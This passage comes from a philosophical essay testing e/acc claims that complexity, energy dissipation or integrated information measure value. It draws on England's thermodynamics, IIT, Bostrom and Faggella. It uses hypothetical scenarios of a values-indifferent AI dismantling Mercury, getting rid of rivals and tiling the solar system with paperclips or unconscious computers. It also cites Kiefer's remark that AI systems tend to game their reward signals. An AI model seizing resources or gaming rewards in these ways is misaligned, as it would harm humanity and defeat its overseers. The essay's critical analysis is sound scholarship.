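The e/acc founders predict that clever machines without experience would lose out to conscious ones. If they are right, the silent swarm would not last long, and its high scores on energy and complexity measures would matter less. The prediction would not rule out the inert tiling, because a conscious AI might enjoy making paperclips and then, as its last step, turn itself into paperclips. It also wouldn't apply to an AI that had already got rid of its rivals, since nobody would be left to outcompete it.

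### England's equation

For the thermodynamic half of the prediction, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* cites the physicist Jeremy England. His central result is an equation for the odds of one outcome over another. Perunov, Marsland and England (2016), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, consider a large collection of particles whose surroundings stay at a fixed temperature, while an outside force that changes over time does work on the particles. A dish of chemicals in a warm water bath would qualify if someone kept shaking it. The particles start in state I, and the equation compares their chances of being in state II or state III after a given time. In simplified notation it is

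ln [P(II) / P(III)] = −ΔD + ΔR + ΔΨ − ΔΦ

where P is the probability of ending up in a state and each Δ is the value for II minus the value for III.

| Term | What it measures | Which outcome it favours |
|---|---|---|
| D | Distance from thermal equilibrium, the state that undriven matter settles into | The closer one |
| R | How likely the process is to run backwards to the start (as a logarithm) | The more easily reversed one |
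| Ψ | Average work turned into heat on the way there | The one that dissipates more |
| Φ | Spread of that dissipation across the possible routes | The one that dissipates more reliably |

A state can be more likely because it is easier to leave, odd as that seems. The same barriers slow travel in both directions, just as a high mountain pass makes a village hard to reach and hard to leave.

Dissipation in the equation is in units of kT, roughly the energy of a random thermal jolt. If forming II dissipates 3 units more on average than forming III, and everything else is equal, II is e³, or about 20, times as likely. If the spread term is also 3 units higher for II, the advantage disappears. If the spread is equal but II is 5 units further from equilibrium, III is about seven times as likely as II, even though forming III dissipates less.

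The derivation starts from physicist Gavin Crooks's 1999 result that the more heat a process releases, the less likely its exact reverse becomes. A billiard ball slightly warms the cloth as it rolls to a stop, but nobody sees the cloth cool and set the ball rolling. In a 2014 draft, Perunov and colleagues illustrate their extension of this result with a particle that can hop left or right over equal barriers. They make the left-hand barrier and the energy of the left-hand state rise and fall together, so that the barrier to returning from the left stays constant. Hops to the left happen mostly when the left-hand barrier is low, and those hops release heat. With barriers of 10 kT, a hop to the left is about 150 times as likely as a hop to the right when the left-hand barrier is lowest, and 27 times as likely averaged over a cycle.

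The equation counts the heat released on the way to a state, which can differ greatly from the heat the state gives off once it exists. In *Jeremy England on Biology, Thermodynamics, and the Bible*, an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, England compared an outside force to ski lifts in a mountain range. A lift can carry someone over a ridge into a valley with no lift back. They absorbed energy to get there, but the valley itself may offer none. The finished stack of paperclips could be such a valley, since dismantling Mercury would release an enormous amount of heat, after which the clips would sit inert.

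### How general the tendency is

When Carroll asked England what rule makes matter absorb energy as fast as possible, England answered that "there is no such rule". In one simulation, his group shook a tangle of weights and springs that could hook together and come apart, and it rearranged itself to absorb an unusually large amount of energy at the shaking frequency. In other systems, they found that matter settled into arrangements that absorb unusually little. England links this second result to how living things maintain themselves, because most ways of adding energy to a body damage it, as gamma rays would even if they carried no more energy than a sandwich.

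Other researchers share his caution. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) calls the idea "still somewhat controversial" and points out that a path can be far more likely than its own reverse without being more likely than a completely different path. England made a similar concession in 2015, writing that dissipative adaptation "should seem like too simple an idea to be true". A reader quoted this line under *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a critical essay on LessWrong.

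A bolder hypothesis is that systems out of equilibrium tend to produce entropy as fast as they can. In an early success, Garth Paltridge used it to calculate temperatures in the Earth's atmosphere that roughly matched measurements. But supporters disagree about whether this applies to a whole system or to each part of it, and *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026), which develops a model of this kind, still describes precise experimental tests as insufficiently developed.

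Evidence is mixed on whether dissipating more energy helps living cells. *A minimal scenario for the origin of non-equilibrium order* (2024) describes a case where it does. Mistakes stall the copying of molecules such as DNA, and proofreading that uses more energy removes them with less delay, so selection for fast copying creates pressure to dissipate more. But *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate* (2017) argues that the quality of a life-supporting process can't depend on dissipation alone, and mentions models of sensory systems in which more dissipation would upset the concentrations that cells need.

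*A Formal Physical Framework for the Origin of Life* (2026) defends a stronger tendency, in which selection favours the history with the most total dissipation. A system may therefore dissipate less for a while if that leads to an innovation that lets it dissipate far more later. This allows for something like investment, which suits e/acc, but it also makes the claim harder to test, because someone could describe almost any period of low dissipation as preparation for higher dissipation later.

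The best physical argument for intelligence concerns prediction. According to *On the thermodynamics of prediction under dissipative adaptation* (2020), a system must dissipate at least a corresponding amount of work for any information it stores about its past that doesn't help it predict what comes next. If a sensor stores 10 bits about yesterday's weather and only 4 of them bear on today's, it must dissipate at least about 4 kT of heat for the other 6. So where conditions reward efficiency, physics can favour structures that predict well. But a good predictor need not feel anything. England's equation contains energies, temperatures and probabilities, so it would give a conscious swarm no advantage over an unconscious one that absorbed and dissipated sunlight in the same way.

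England has also objected to people using his work to settle larger questions. Dan Brown put a fictional Jeremy England into his novel *Origin*. *Torah and the Thermodynamics of Life*, in the Jewish Review of Books, recounts that England, an observant Jew, replied in The Wall Street Journal that Brown had misunderstood what the research implied for religion. England told Carroll that physics and biology are different languages. If someone throws a cat off a tower, a physicist can work out how fast it lands, but whether it is still alive is a question for biology. In Nautilus he suggested that understanding ourselves takes more than science. Since he thinks physics has no definition of "alive", he is unlikely to look there for a definition of "good".

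### A tree, two planets and a black hole

*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* accepts England's derivation and examines what it can predict. Its example is a tree sealed off so that only radiation gets in or out. The tree absorbs sunlight, builds sugar, burns it and gives off heat. If the tree dies and rots, sunlight falls on bare soil and still becomes heat. The dissipation is about the same, and the dead plot is closer to equilibrium, so the equation gives no reason to expect a tree there in the long run.

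Similarly, the Earth as a whole takes in sunlight and radiates heat to space, and would do so without life. The essay notes that Mercury, which has no life, is small but so close to the Sun that it receives roughly as much sunlight as the Earth. Mercury's dark rock reflects less than a tenth of that sunlight, while the Earth reflects about 30%, mostly from clouds, so Mercury turns about a quarter more sunlight into heat. Life alters how much sunlight the Earth absorbs, since a forest is darker than sand, but only slightly. The chemistry that determines whether life arises on a planet is in the equation's other terms, and nobody can calculate those without already knowing the chemistry.

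A swarm of computers around the Sun is a better case for e/acc than a tree, because it would catch light that now escapes into space and turn it into heat. That would count in its favour if the other terms were equal, but computers are very far from equilibrium. A shell of black foil would also dissipate just as much sunlight without any computers.

The equation doesn't apply to the universe as a whole, because as far as anyone knows there is no outside force driving it. The Earth gets energy from the Sun and a cell gets it from food, but the universe can only use up the free energy it already has. So England's result can't support the founders' claim about what the universe favours, although parts of it, such as a planet near a star, may meet the equation's conditions.

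Someone might argue instead that the second law, which does cover the universe, favours whatever makes the most entropy. In *A Larger Estimate of the Entropy of the Universe*, Egan and Lineweaver (2009) tallied the entropy of the observable universe by source, in units of Boltzmann's constant, k.

| Source | Entropy (k) |
|---|---|
| Giant black holes at the centres of galaxies | 3 × 10¹⁰⁴ |
| Black holes left by dead stars | 6 × 10⁹⁷ |
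| Light and other radiation | 5 × 10⁸⁹ |
| Gas between stars and between galaxies | 7 × 10⁸¹ |
| Stars | 10⁸¹ |

The top figure could be off by a factor of about two, which would not change the ranking. Egan and Lineweaver also put the entropy of the cosmic event horizon, the boundary beyond which events can never affect us, at about 2.6 × 10¹²², far above everything inside it. *A New Census of the Universe's Entropy* (2024) finds that very large black holes formed without stars could dominate the total, if they exist. *Replacing Anthropy with entropy* (2008) estimates that matter falling into black holes produces entropy vastly faster than any other known source.

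The LessWrong essay compares feeding a mass of nutrients to bacteria with throwing it into a black hole. An organism that burns a kilogram of sugar releases about 16 million joules, which at body temperature makes about 4 × 10²⁷ k of entropy, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Dropping the same kilogram into the nearest known black hole, which has nearly ten times the Sun's mass, would add about 10⁴⁸ k. Even a perfect machine that converted the whole kilogram into heat at room temperature would make only about 2 × 10³⁷ k. On a rough calculation, dropping five thousand tonnes of scrap into that black hole would make about as much entropy as the Earth has made from all the sunlight it has ever absorbed.

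Verdon could reply that he never asked for maximum entropy. He wants civilisation to capture free energy and keep going, and matter inside a black hole does no more work for anyone. That is a good reason not to throw planets into black holes, but it comes from valuing civilisation, not from the second law. The essay adds that even if physics did favour self-replicators, the best one might be a mindless paperclip maker.

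### Competition without experience

The founders also appeal to evolution for support. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom questions the assumption that evolution will keep producing things we value because it has so far. He describes two ways it might not, as possibilities rather than predictions.

In one scenario, people have copied their minds into computers. A mind that needs arithmetic rents a specialised module and drops its own ability, then later does the same with language and with decisions about its own affairs. Minds that keep doing everything themselves, as some people sew their own clothes for pleasure, fall behind. The economy might end up as a network of modules trading with one another, none of them organised like a person. If experience requires many abilities to work together in one mind, this economy could be immensely productive without containing any conscious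 beings.

In the other, consciousness survives but enjoyment doesn't. Bostrom suggests that much of what makes life worth living, such as humour, dancing and art, spread partly because it shows off health and skill. Agents that can prove their abilities with a simple test, or by opening their code to inspection, don't need such displays, and those that keep them up have less to invest. If two agents each earn 10% a year, and one reinvests everything while the other spends a tenth of its income on fun, the first will be nearly a hundred times richer after 500 years.

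Bostrom thinks that under some conditions the only remedy would be global coordination, with a body strong enough to tax or subsidise ways of life so that the ones worth having can compete. The e/acc founders oppose such control because it reduces variety. But in Bostrom's example, variety followed by selection is what removes the dancers. Even without such coordination, people who already own most of the resources could keep dancing for a long time without growing, provided that faster-growing agents respected their property. This could happen, but it depends on the law and goodwill of the faster-growing agents, and a values-indifferent AI has no goodwill.

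The philosopher Susan Schneider gives a more direct reason to doubt that highly intelligent systems would be conscious, in *Artificial You* (2019) and earlier essays. People seem to need conscious attention mainly for new or difficult tasks. A learner driver thinks about every gear change, while an experienced driver can get home and remember nothing of the journey. A superintelligence might be expert at everything, so it might have no use for slow, deliberate attention. Schneider concludes that consciousness may be obsolete in such a system, and recommends waiting for evidence instead of assuming either answer.

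Her argument is weakest for an AI that faces strong competition. An expert driver still pays attention when a child runs into the road, and a superintelligence with equally clever rivals would keep meeting situations it hadn't seen. It would also have unsolved problems, because learning more mathematics would still leave hard questions. But this only shows that it would need some way to handle novelty, which may or may not require consciousness.

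### What experience might do

Some evidence suggests that consciousness has a useful function in people. Patients with blindsight have damage to the visual cortex and report seeing nothing in part of their field of view, yet they can guess the position of objects there far better than chance. They rarely use this information unless someone asks them to guess. In a 1998 experiment, Robert Clark and Larry Squire played people a tone followed by a puff of air to the eye. When the tone and puff overlapped, people learned to blink at the tone whether or not they had noticed the connection. When a short gap separated them, only people who had noticed the connection learned to blink.

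Findings like these fit global workspace theory, developed by the psychologist Bernard Baars and the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene. On this theory, many specialised brain processes work in parallel, and information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to all of them at once. A person who consciously sees a glass can reach for it, name it, remember it and decide not to drink from it. If capable machines also need such a broadcast, and if consciousness is that broadcast, the founders could be right.

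In 1890 William James argued that if pleasure and pain had no effects, it would be a strange coincidence that burns hurt and food is pleasant, since evolution could just as well have paired them the other way round. This is a good reason to think that feelings affect what animals do, but it doesn't show that every agent needs feelings to do the same job. Evolution works with the parts it has, and an agent built differently might manage without feelings, just as aeroplanes fly without feathers.

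Functionalists think that any system organised in the right way is conscious, so they don't need experience to be a separate advantage. The philosopher David Chalmers asks us to imagine replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job. The person would still behave normally and say that coffee smells good, so it would be odd if their experience had faded away along the way. If this is convincing, a machine that copies a brain's organisation closely enough is conscious. We can infer much less from the argument about a machine built on other principles, and nobody would design the silent swarm by copying neurons.

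### Where the science stands

In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues drew a checklist of 14 indicator properties from several leading theories of consciousness. One such property is a workspace with limited capacity that broadcasts its contents. They found no strong candidate for consciousness among existing systems, but also no obvious technical barrier to building a system with most of the properties. An overlapping group set out the method again in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2025. The checklist is only as reliable as the theories behind it, and it assumes, as a working hypothesis, that the right computation is enough for consciousness.

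The neuroscientist Anil Seth disputes that assumption. His position, biological naturalism, is that consciousness probably depends on being alive. Brains exist to keep bodies going, and on his view our most basic experiences are closely tied to predicting and regulating the body's chemistry. A brain's activity also can't be separated from its physical material as neatly as a program can from a laptop. If Seth is right, greater capability won't make ordinary digital computers conscious, and we should expect mindless successors by default. Integrated information theory is even less favourable to consciousness in conventional computers.

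Experiments haven't settled which theory of consciousness is right, even for people. In 2025 a large collaboration published a test of global workspace theory and integrated information theory in *Nature*. It used brain recordings from 256 people to test predictions that supporters of both theories had agreed on beforehand. Some of each theory's predictions were confirmed and others failed.

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues reported a workspace-like structure in language models. This matters for the founders' claim because it suggests that training for capability may produce something like the organisation that one major theory identifies with consciousness. But a workspace is a way of sharing information, and supporters and critics of the theory disagree about whether that is enough for experience. Language models also learn from human writing, which might push them towards humanlike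 organisation, so an AI trained on something else might not develop it. And finding a workspace in successful systems doesn't show that systems without one would lose to them.

In *On the possibility of deep alignment*, the philosopher Alex Kiefer (2025) uses thermodynamics, as Verdon does, but reaches a very different conclusion. He argues that living things have desires because their physical activity and their thinking are the same process, and random fluctuations in their parts help produce their behaviour. Engineers suppress such fluctuations in digital computers to keep every bit a clean 0 or 1. In his view, a digital agent therefore only simulates wanting things, and he sees AI systems' tendency to game their reward signals as a symptom of this. He says that even committed transhumanists couldn't calmly accept a takeover by machines without subjective valuation or feeling, which would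 be "an unmitigated disaster for life".

Kiefer also says that digital systems can share what they know easily and without loss, and that this is in tension with real agency, which needs knowledge that is lost when its hardware fails. That is awkward for the founders, because it gives an obvious competitive advantage to the machines that he thinks value nothing. But he expects such machines to be poor at pursuing goals of their own, which would be a disadvantage. His account of agency is very broad. He uses a fire as a simple example of life and admits that his basic definition seems to exclude no physical system, so his argument depends mostly on his claim about the scale at which a digital system acts. He notes that his argument is about value and motivation rather than consciousness, although he thinks similar criteria probably apply to both.

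### What evidence would settle it

The founders' prediction holds only if capable agents need some particular kind of organisation and that organisation brings experience with it. Researchers could test the first condition without solving the problem of consciousness. They could train systems with and without a workspace, using the same amount of energy, and compare them on unfamiliar tasks, or set one integrated agent against a market of Bostrom's specialised modules. If the integrated design kept winning as the systems grew, competition would favour it. If the modules won, or if the gap closed with scale as Schneider's argument suggests, the founders' prediction would be in doubt whatever consciousness turns out to be.

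The second is much harder, because every test of consciousness relies at some point on people's reports of their own experience. A theory would become more credible if it predicted those reports in new situations where its rivals got them wrong, and then gave sensible results for infants, patients who can't speak, and animals. Researchers could then apply it to machines with some confidence, although that confidence would be less justified the more a machine's design differed from a brain's.

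A machine's own statements are poor evidence that it is conscious, because a model trained on millions of human descriptions of experience can produce more. Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner proposed keeping an AI from learning anything about consciousness, then testing whether it could grasp ideas such as surviving the death of its body or swapping bodies with someone else. It would be striking if a machine came up with such ideas by itself. A machine that failed might still be conscious, as a mouse presumably is. Today's language models can't take the test because their training data already contains these ideas.

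Schneider also suggests replacing a small part of a person's brain with a chip and asking whether any experience has gone missing. If patients consistently lost some kind of experience no matter how much engineers improved the chips, that would be evidence that silicon can't support it. A report of no difference would be less informative, because a chip that exactly reproduced the work of the missing neurons would lead the patient to give that report whether or not any experience had been lost.

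## Whether adding a condition repairs the measures

A defender of complexity could keep a measure but count only systems that have minds. This would exclude mindless machines by rule, so the defender would not need to predict, as the e/acc founders do, that such machines will lose. The rule would work only if someone could tell which systems have minds. Integrated information theory offers a single number that measures both complexity and consciousness.

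### Phi

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed integrated information theory in 2004. Its measure, phi, is high when a system's parts affect one another so much that the system cannot be divided into two nearly independent parts.

Scott Aaronson's *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* describes an early version of the formula for phi. The calculation divides a system into two parts, A and B, sets the units in A at random, holds those in B fixed, and measures how many bits of variation this causes in B's next state. It then does the same in the other direction and adds the two figures. Phi is the total for the division where that total is lowest, after an adjustment for divisions into very unequal parts.

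In one group of four lamps, each lamp switches on or off once a second. Lamps 1 and 2 copy each other, and so do lamps 3 and 4. If you divide the group between the pairs, neither pair affects the other, so phi is zero. If the lamps instead form a ring where each copies the one on its left, any division leaves at least one lamp on each side copying a lamp on the other, and phi is 2 bits. A ring of a million lamps also has a phi of 2 bits, because cutting it in half still breaks only two links. A high phi requires many connections across every possible division.

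Newer versions are much more elaborate. Tononi and Boly (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory*, start from five features that they think every experience has. For example, every experience is a single whole, since nobody has the left half of an experience of a bedroom while someone else has the right half. They turn each feature into a requirement on how physical parts affect one another. Where candidate systems overlap, only the one with the most integrated information is conscious. They think that in people this system is probably a region towards the back of the cortex, and that the rest of the body is an aggregate of trillions of tiny systems, which they call "ontological dust".

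Phi should track at least one change that energy use misses. Tononi and Boly describe a sleeper who stops dreaming. The body weighs the same, stays warm and its organs are intact, but a small change in how cortical neurons influence one another has ended the experience. Integrated information theory predicts that phi collapses at that moment.

It also deals with most of the test cases. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, say that aggregates like heaps of sand are not conscious, and the same should be true of heaps of paperclips. Tononi and Boly think that stars and planets probably exist only for observers, as collections of much smaller entities. A bacterium might have a little phi, but far less than a person. This ranking is much closer to most people's judgements than Chaisson's, and Tononi and Boly give it some moral weight by calling conscious existence "the only existence worth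 being".

### Aaronson's matrix and Tononi's grid

In 2014 Aaronson looked for a simple system with enormous phi and found one in the mathematics of error correction. CD and DVD players use codes that spread each piece of data across many symbols, so that a scratch doesn't destroy any of it. The encoding multiplies a list of numbers by a grid of numbers called a Vandermonde matrix, which makes every large set of outputs depend on every large set of inputs. Aaronson showed that a slightly altered version has a phi equal to half its total information content. With a list of about 10¹⁴ numbers, the system's phi would exceed any plausible upper limit for a human brain, although the system only evaluates a polynomial.

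Aaronson argues that a real machine could do this calculation with many small gates, each connected to only a few others, and still integrate information nearly as well, so phi need not fall much. He adds that the system would have feedback if its output became its next input.

Tononi replied with a 14-page essay, which Aaronson published with his own response in *Giulio Tononi and Me*. Tononi accepted the conclusion and extended it, saying that a large enough flat square grid of XOR gates, which output 1 when exactly one of their two inputs is 1, would be conscious. The grid's phi grows as the square root of the number of gates. Splitting a grid of a million gates in half means cutting across about a thousand rows, so its phi is on the order of a thousand. A single line of gates, like the ring of lamps, has almost no phi however long it is.

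Tononi defended this result by comparing it with Copernicus's, since common sense was also wrong about the Sun going round the Earth. Aaronson replied that we know what we mean by "conscious" only through clear cases, such as people being conscious and toasters not. He compared a theory that gets these wrong to a thermometer that shows boiling water as colder than ice. He also objected that Tononi relies on clear cases himself when he counts the theory's low scores for the cerebellum and dreamless sleep as successes. Removing the cerebellum, which has 69 billion neurons, hardly affects a patient's consciousness. But Aaronson asked how Tononi knows that the cerebellum has no consciousness of its own, if a grid of gates can be conscious.

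Tononi has a partial answer, because patients without a cerebellum can report that their experience hasn't changed, but a grid can't report anything. In *What is IIT?*, the philosopher Pautz (2018) doesn't regard simple systems with high phi as a decisive objection. Still, a theory's success with people who can report their experiences gives only weak support for such a surprising claim about things that can't.

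The dispute matters a lot to anyone who wants to maximise phi. By the square-root rule, a grid would need about 10²⁸ gates to reach the 10¹⁴ bits that Aaronson considers more than a brain could have. At ten transistors a gate and the transistor density of Nvidia's B200, the silicon would weigh about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ kg, less than a hundred-millionth of Mercury's mass. A values-indifferent AI could build a huge number of such grids from one planet if it could connect the gates in each into one sheet.

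If Aaronson is right, these grids would be no more conscious or valuable than paperclips. If Tononi is right, they would be conscious, but it isn't clear that they would be worth building. He compares the grid's structure to the experience of staring at a blank wall, which contains a great many points and relations between them. If so, the AI would have filled the solar system with something like the experience of empty space, and phi would rank that experience above every human life. Phi doesn't measure whether an experience is pleasant or painful, or whether the subject would want it to continue.

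### Why a computer scores so little

The theory attributes much less consciousness to computers. In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) analysed pairs of systems built from simple on-off units, where one system was a basic stored-program computer that exactly simulated the other. The two did the same thing, but according to the theory they would not have the same experience, whatever function the computer was simulating. The researchers conclude that a computer could reproduce our behaviour, possibly even by simulating our neurons, without reproducing our consciousness. Tononi and Koch had earlier said that computers running faithful simulations of a human brain "would experience next to nothing".

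This follows from measuring physical connections rather than what the program describes. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of objections to machine consciousness, explains that phi stays low at every level of description because even a richly connected simulated network has to run on components such as a serial processor. It's a little like one actor reading all the parts in a play, where the characters argue with one another but only one person is on stage. According to Tononi and Boly, a language model scores zero for the further reason that information typically flows through its network in only one direction.

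So if the theory is right, the silent swarm has almost no phi as long as it runs on conventional computers, and the condition excludes it. But the AI could choose other hardware. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) points out that the theory doesn't require biology, and that a silicon brain with a causal structure very like ours would be as conscious as we are. Making the swarm count would therefore require rewiring it, even if its calculations stayed exactly the same.

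Functionalists find that hard to accept, since they think consciousness depends on what a system does, but not all of them would include every computer. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) proposes that a system must reproduce the internal organisation that matters in a conscious one, including how it would respond to interventions on its parts. A giant table listing the right response to every possible history would fail this test. A stored-program computer might pass or fail, depending on how its hardware and software are organised. The same swarm could therefore count under one theory and score almost nothing under another.

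### What the 2025 experiment tested

The large experiment on rival theories of consciousness mentioned earlier helps less with this choice than one might hope. In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) showed people faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Integrated information theory predicted that the back of the cortex would hold the content of the experience for as long as the picture lasted, and that its areas would stay in synchrony throughout.

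The results fit the theory's prediction about location well. From electrodes in the back of the brain, the researchers could tell which way a face was turned about 95% of the time, and adding signals from the front of the brain didn't improve their decoding. The results fit the prediction about timing less well. Some of the electrodes at the back, 25 out of 657, stayed active for as long as the picture was visible, as predicted, but information about which way a face was turned faded after half a second. In the main analysis, the researchers also didn't find the predicted synchrony, only brief synchrony at lower frequencies than the theory had specified. They had agreed beforehand that this would count against the theory.

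Its main rival, global workspace theory, did no better. The theory predicted activity in the prefrontal cortex when a picture disappeared, but almost none appeared. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* notes that the consortium declined to give a verdict. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) plan further tests in monkeys and mice in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

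These tests did not measure phi. Ferrante and colleagues say that the mathematical core of either theory is difficult to test directly, so they tested claims about where and when consciousness occurs in the brain. A supporter could give up the claim about synchrony and keep the formula. We would also have learned little about grids or computers from a perfect result, because many theories could place vision in the back of the cortex and still differ about consciousness outside the brain.

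### Dynamical depth

Deacon and Koutroufinis start from living things. In *Dynamical Depth*, the anthropologist Terrence Deacon asks why computers differ so radically from brains in whether they have experience. He attributes the difference to the kind of dynamics, not to the number of parts, the number of operations or even logical depth. Deacon and Koutroufinis (2014), in *Complexity and Dynamical Depth*, explain what separates the nested levels that their measure counts.

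The lowest level is a process that runs down, such as coffee cooling. The next level contains dissipative systems such as a whirlpool, which speeds up the draining of the basin and so helps use up what sustains it. Life begins at the level where two or more such processes combine and keep each other from running out.

Deacon illustrates this with an imaginary chemical system that he calls an autogen. A group of molecules speed up one another's formation, and a by-product of their reactions assembles itself into a shell, as the coat proteins of some viruses do. Without the shell, the molecules would drift apart and the reactions that supply its material would stop. The combination lasts, and if the shell breaks where raw materials are available, the reactions start again and produce new shells.

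This improves on energy rate density because it places a flame below a cell for a reason unrelated to power. A mindless AI might still pass, however. Suppose the swarm's collectors power its computers, the computers direct repair robots, and the robots replace worn collectors. Each lasts only because of the others. Deacon could object that a designer imposed this arrangement, and that a spare chip will sit unchanged in a drawer for decades, while the parts of a cell constantly break down and rebuild one another.

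That may exclude the swarm as described, but an AI could still score highly by using biology. It could surround the Sun with habitats full of engineered bacteria, each with the same dynamical depth as any other bacterium. If bacteria feel nothing, as the test case assumes, the measure would still count a mindless solar system as progress. Deacon might reject that assumption, since his book *Incomplete Nature* (2011) attributes a basic kind of sentience to single cells. But few people would accept a cloud of bacteria in exchange for the Earth, so the measure would need to specify how much more an animal's mind counts than a bacterium's. That judgment about minds would then determine the ranking.

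### The worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, founder of the AI research firm Emerj, makes the condition explicit. In his essay *A Worthy Successor*, he imagines a posthuman intelligence with so much ability and moral value that you would be glad for it to govern the future in humanity's place. He says it must be conscious and have autopoiesis, a biologists' term for the way living things make themselves. He uses the term to mean an open-ended capacity to develop new powers and new kinds of value.

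Like e/acc, he treats humanity as one stage in a longer process and expects most of what is valuable to lie beyond anything we can imagine. He borrows Spinoza's word *potentia* for the range of powers that living things use to persist, and wants that range to keep expanding. But he doesn't assume that whatever wins will be worthy. He has argued that the current race to build powerful AI is reckless and that governments should coordinate to slow it, because an unconscious successor would be a disaster.

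The silent swarm fails Faggella's test however fast it grows, and so do the paperclips, the useless computation and the bacteria, even though bacteria have been evolving new powers for over three billion years. The requirement of consciousness alone excludes all of these cases. The requirement of open-ended growth affects the result only when minds are present, as with a tiling of identical blissful minds, which has plenty of consciousness and no growth. People who already tie value to minds disagree about that case.

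Requiring both traits still allows some bad futures. A conscious AI could keep gaining new abilities for a billion years while being miserable, or while using them to hurt other conscious beings. Growth might produce new kinds of suffering as readily as new kinds of joy. To exclude these futures, Faggella would have to require that the successor have good experiences and treat others decently, and his test would then depend on welfare as well as consciousness.

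### Changing complexity and nothing else

If complexity is valuable in itself, increasing it should improve a world even when everyone's experience and welfare stay the same. Two hypothetical towns on separate islands each have ten thousand people, whose lives match in every detail. One town is heated by a well-insulated boiler. The other has a leaky system that uses five times as much fuel and is controlled by a machine with a million unnecessary parts. It also has a sealed basement containing a computer memory that stores the results of a year-long hash chain. Both towns have plenty of fuel, and no one ever notices the difference.

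The second town scores higher on the Kardashev scale, energy rate density and logical depth, but it is hard to see what is better about it. If a fire destroyed the basement without hurting anyone, nobody would have lost anything.

Now suppose the two systems stay the same, but everyone in one town has a dull headache for the rest of their lives. As with the city that lost all experience at midnight, the measures would barely change, yet that town is clearly worse off. So in this example, a difference in welfare matters even without a difference in complexity, but not the other way around.

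Vidal and Delahaye could say that the example is unfair because a hash chain is so unattractive. If an undiscovered cave of ancient paintings lay under the second town, many people would feel that destroying the cave was a loss, even if nobody would ever have found it. That feeling deserves some weight, like the one about the last person's forests, but it doesn't support depth. The hash chain could easily be deeper than the paintings, so someone who cares about the cave and not the basement must be responding to something else, perhaps that people once painted the cave and meant something by it.

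### Organic unity

The best case for complexity is about complex experiences and lives. In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), Robert Nozick proposed that a thing has intrinsic value to the extent that it has organic unity, meaning that it unites diverse material into a whole. The more varied the material and the tighter the unity, the greater the value. A painting whose many colours and shapes work together has more organic unity than a plain canvas, while a jumble of colours and shapes has less. Nozick thought this explained why we value works of art, scientific theories and ecosystems, and why we rank animals above plants and people above other animals.

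The same test can be applied inside the towns. In one town people hear a single pleasant chord all day, and in the other they hear a whole repertoire of music, but a meter shows that both groups feel equally good. A hedonist has to rate the towns equally. Pluralists, who also want lives to differ from one another, would choose the second. Here complexity seems to add something that total pleasure leaves out.

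Nozick's organic unity looks a lot like phi, which is also higher for systems that have many different states and bind them into one whole. Aaronson's matrix is therefore a problem for Nozick too. It unites an enormous variety of inputs as tightly as mathematics allows, but nobody thinks this makes a DVD player that uses it very valuable. Organic unity also seems to be the wrong thing to praise in a well-run death camp, where thousands of people and machines work together towards one purpose, because that unity makes the camp worse. In both cases, we have to know whether anyone is conscious and how things are going for them before we can tell whether unity counts in the system's favour.

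One could repair the measures by treating complexity as a multiplier:

value = welfare × (1 + richness)

Here richness stands for the variety and unity of people's lives. The swarm, the paperclips and the stored results all score zero because their welfare is zero, however complex they are. The town with music scores higher than the town with the chord. This is a respectable theory, but it loses most of what made the original measures attractive, because welfare can't be measured with a power meter and richness in this sense isn't energy rate density, logical depth or phi. The formula also gives an odd result when welfare is negative, since it makes a varied life of suffering worse than a monotonous one, which may or may not be right.

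It also matters whether richness has an upper limit. Without one, a planner could halve everyone's happiness while tripling (1 + richness), and the total value under the formula would rise by 50%. Most people who value variety would refuse to keep making such trades indefinitely, so they would set a ceiling. Above that ceiling, extra complexity adds no value, and a future can be better only if it has more lives or happier ones.
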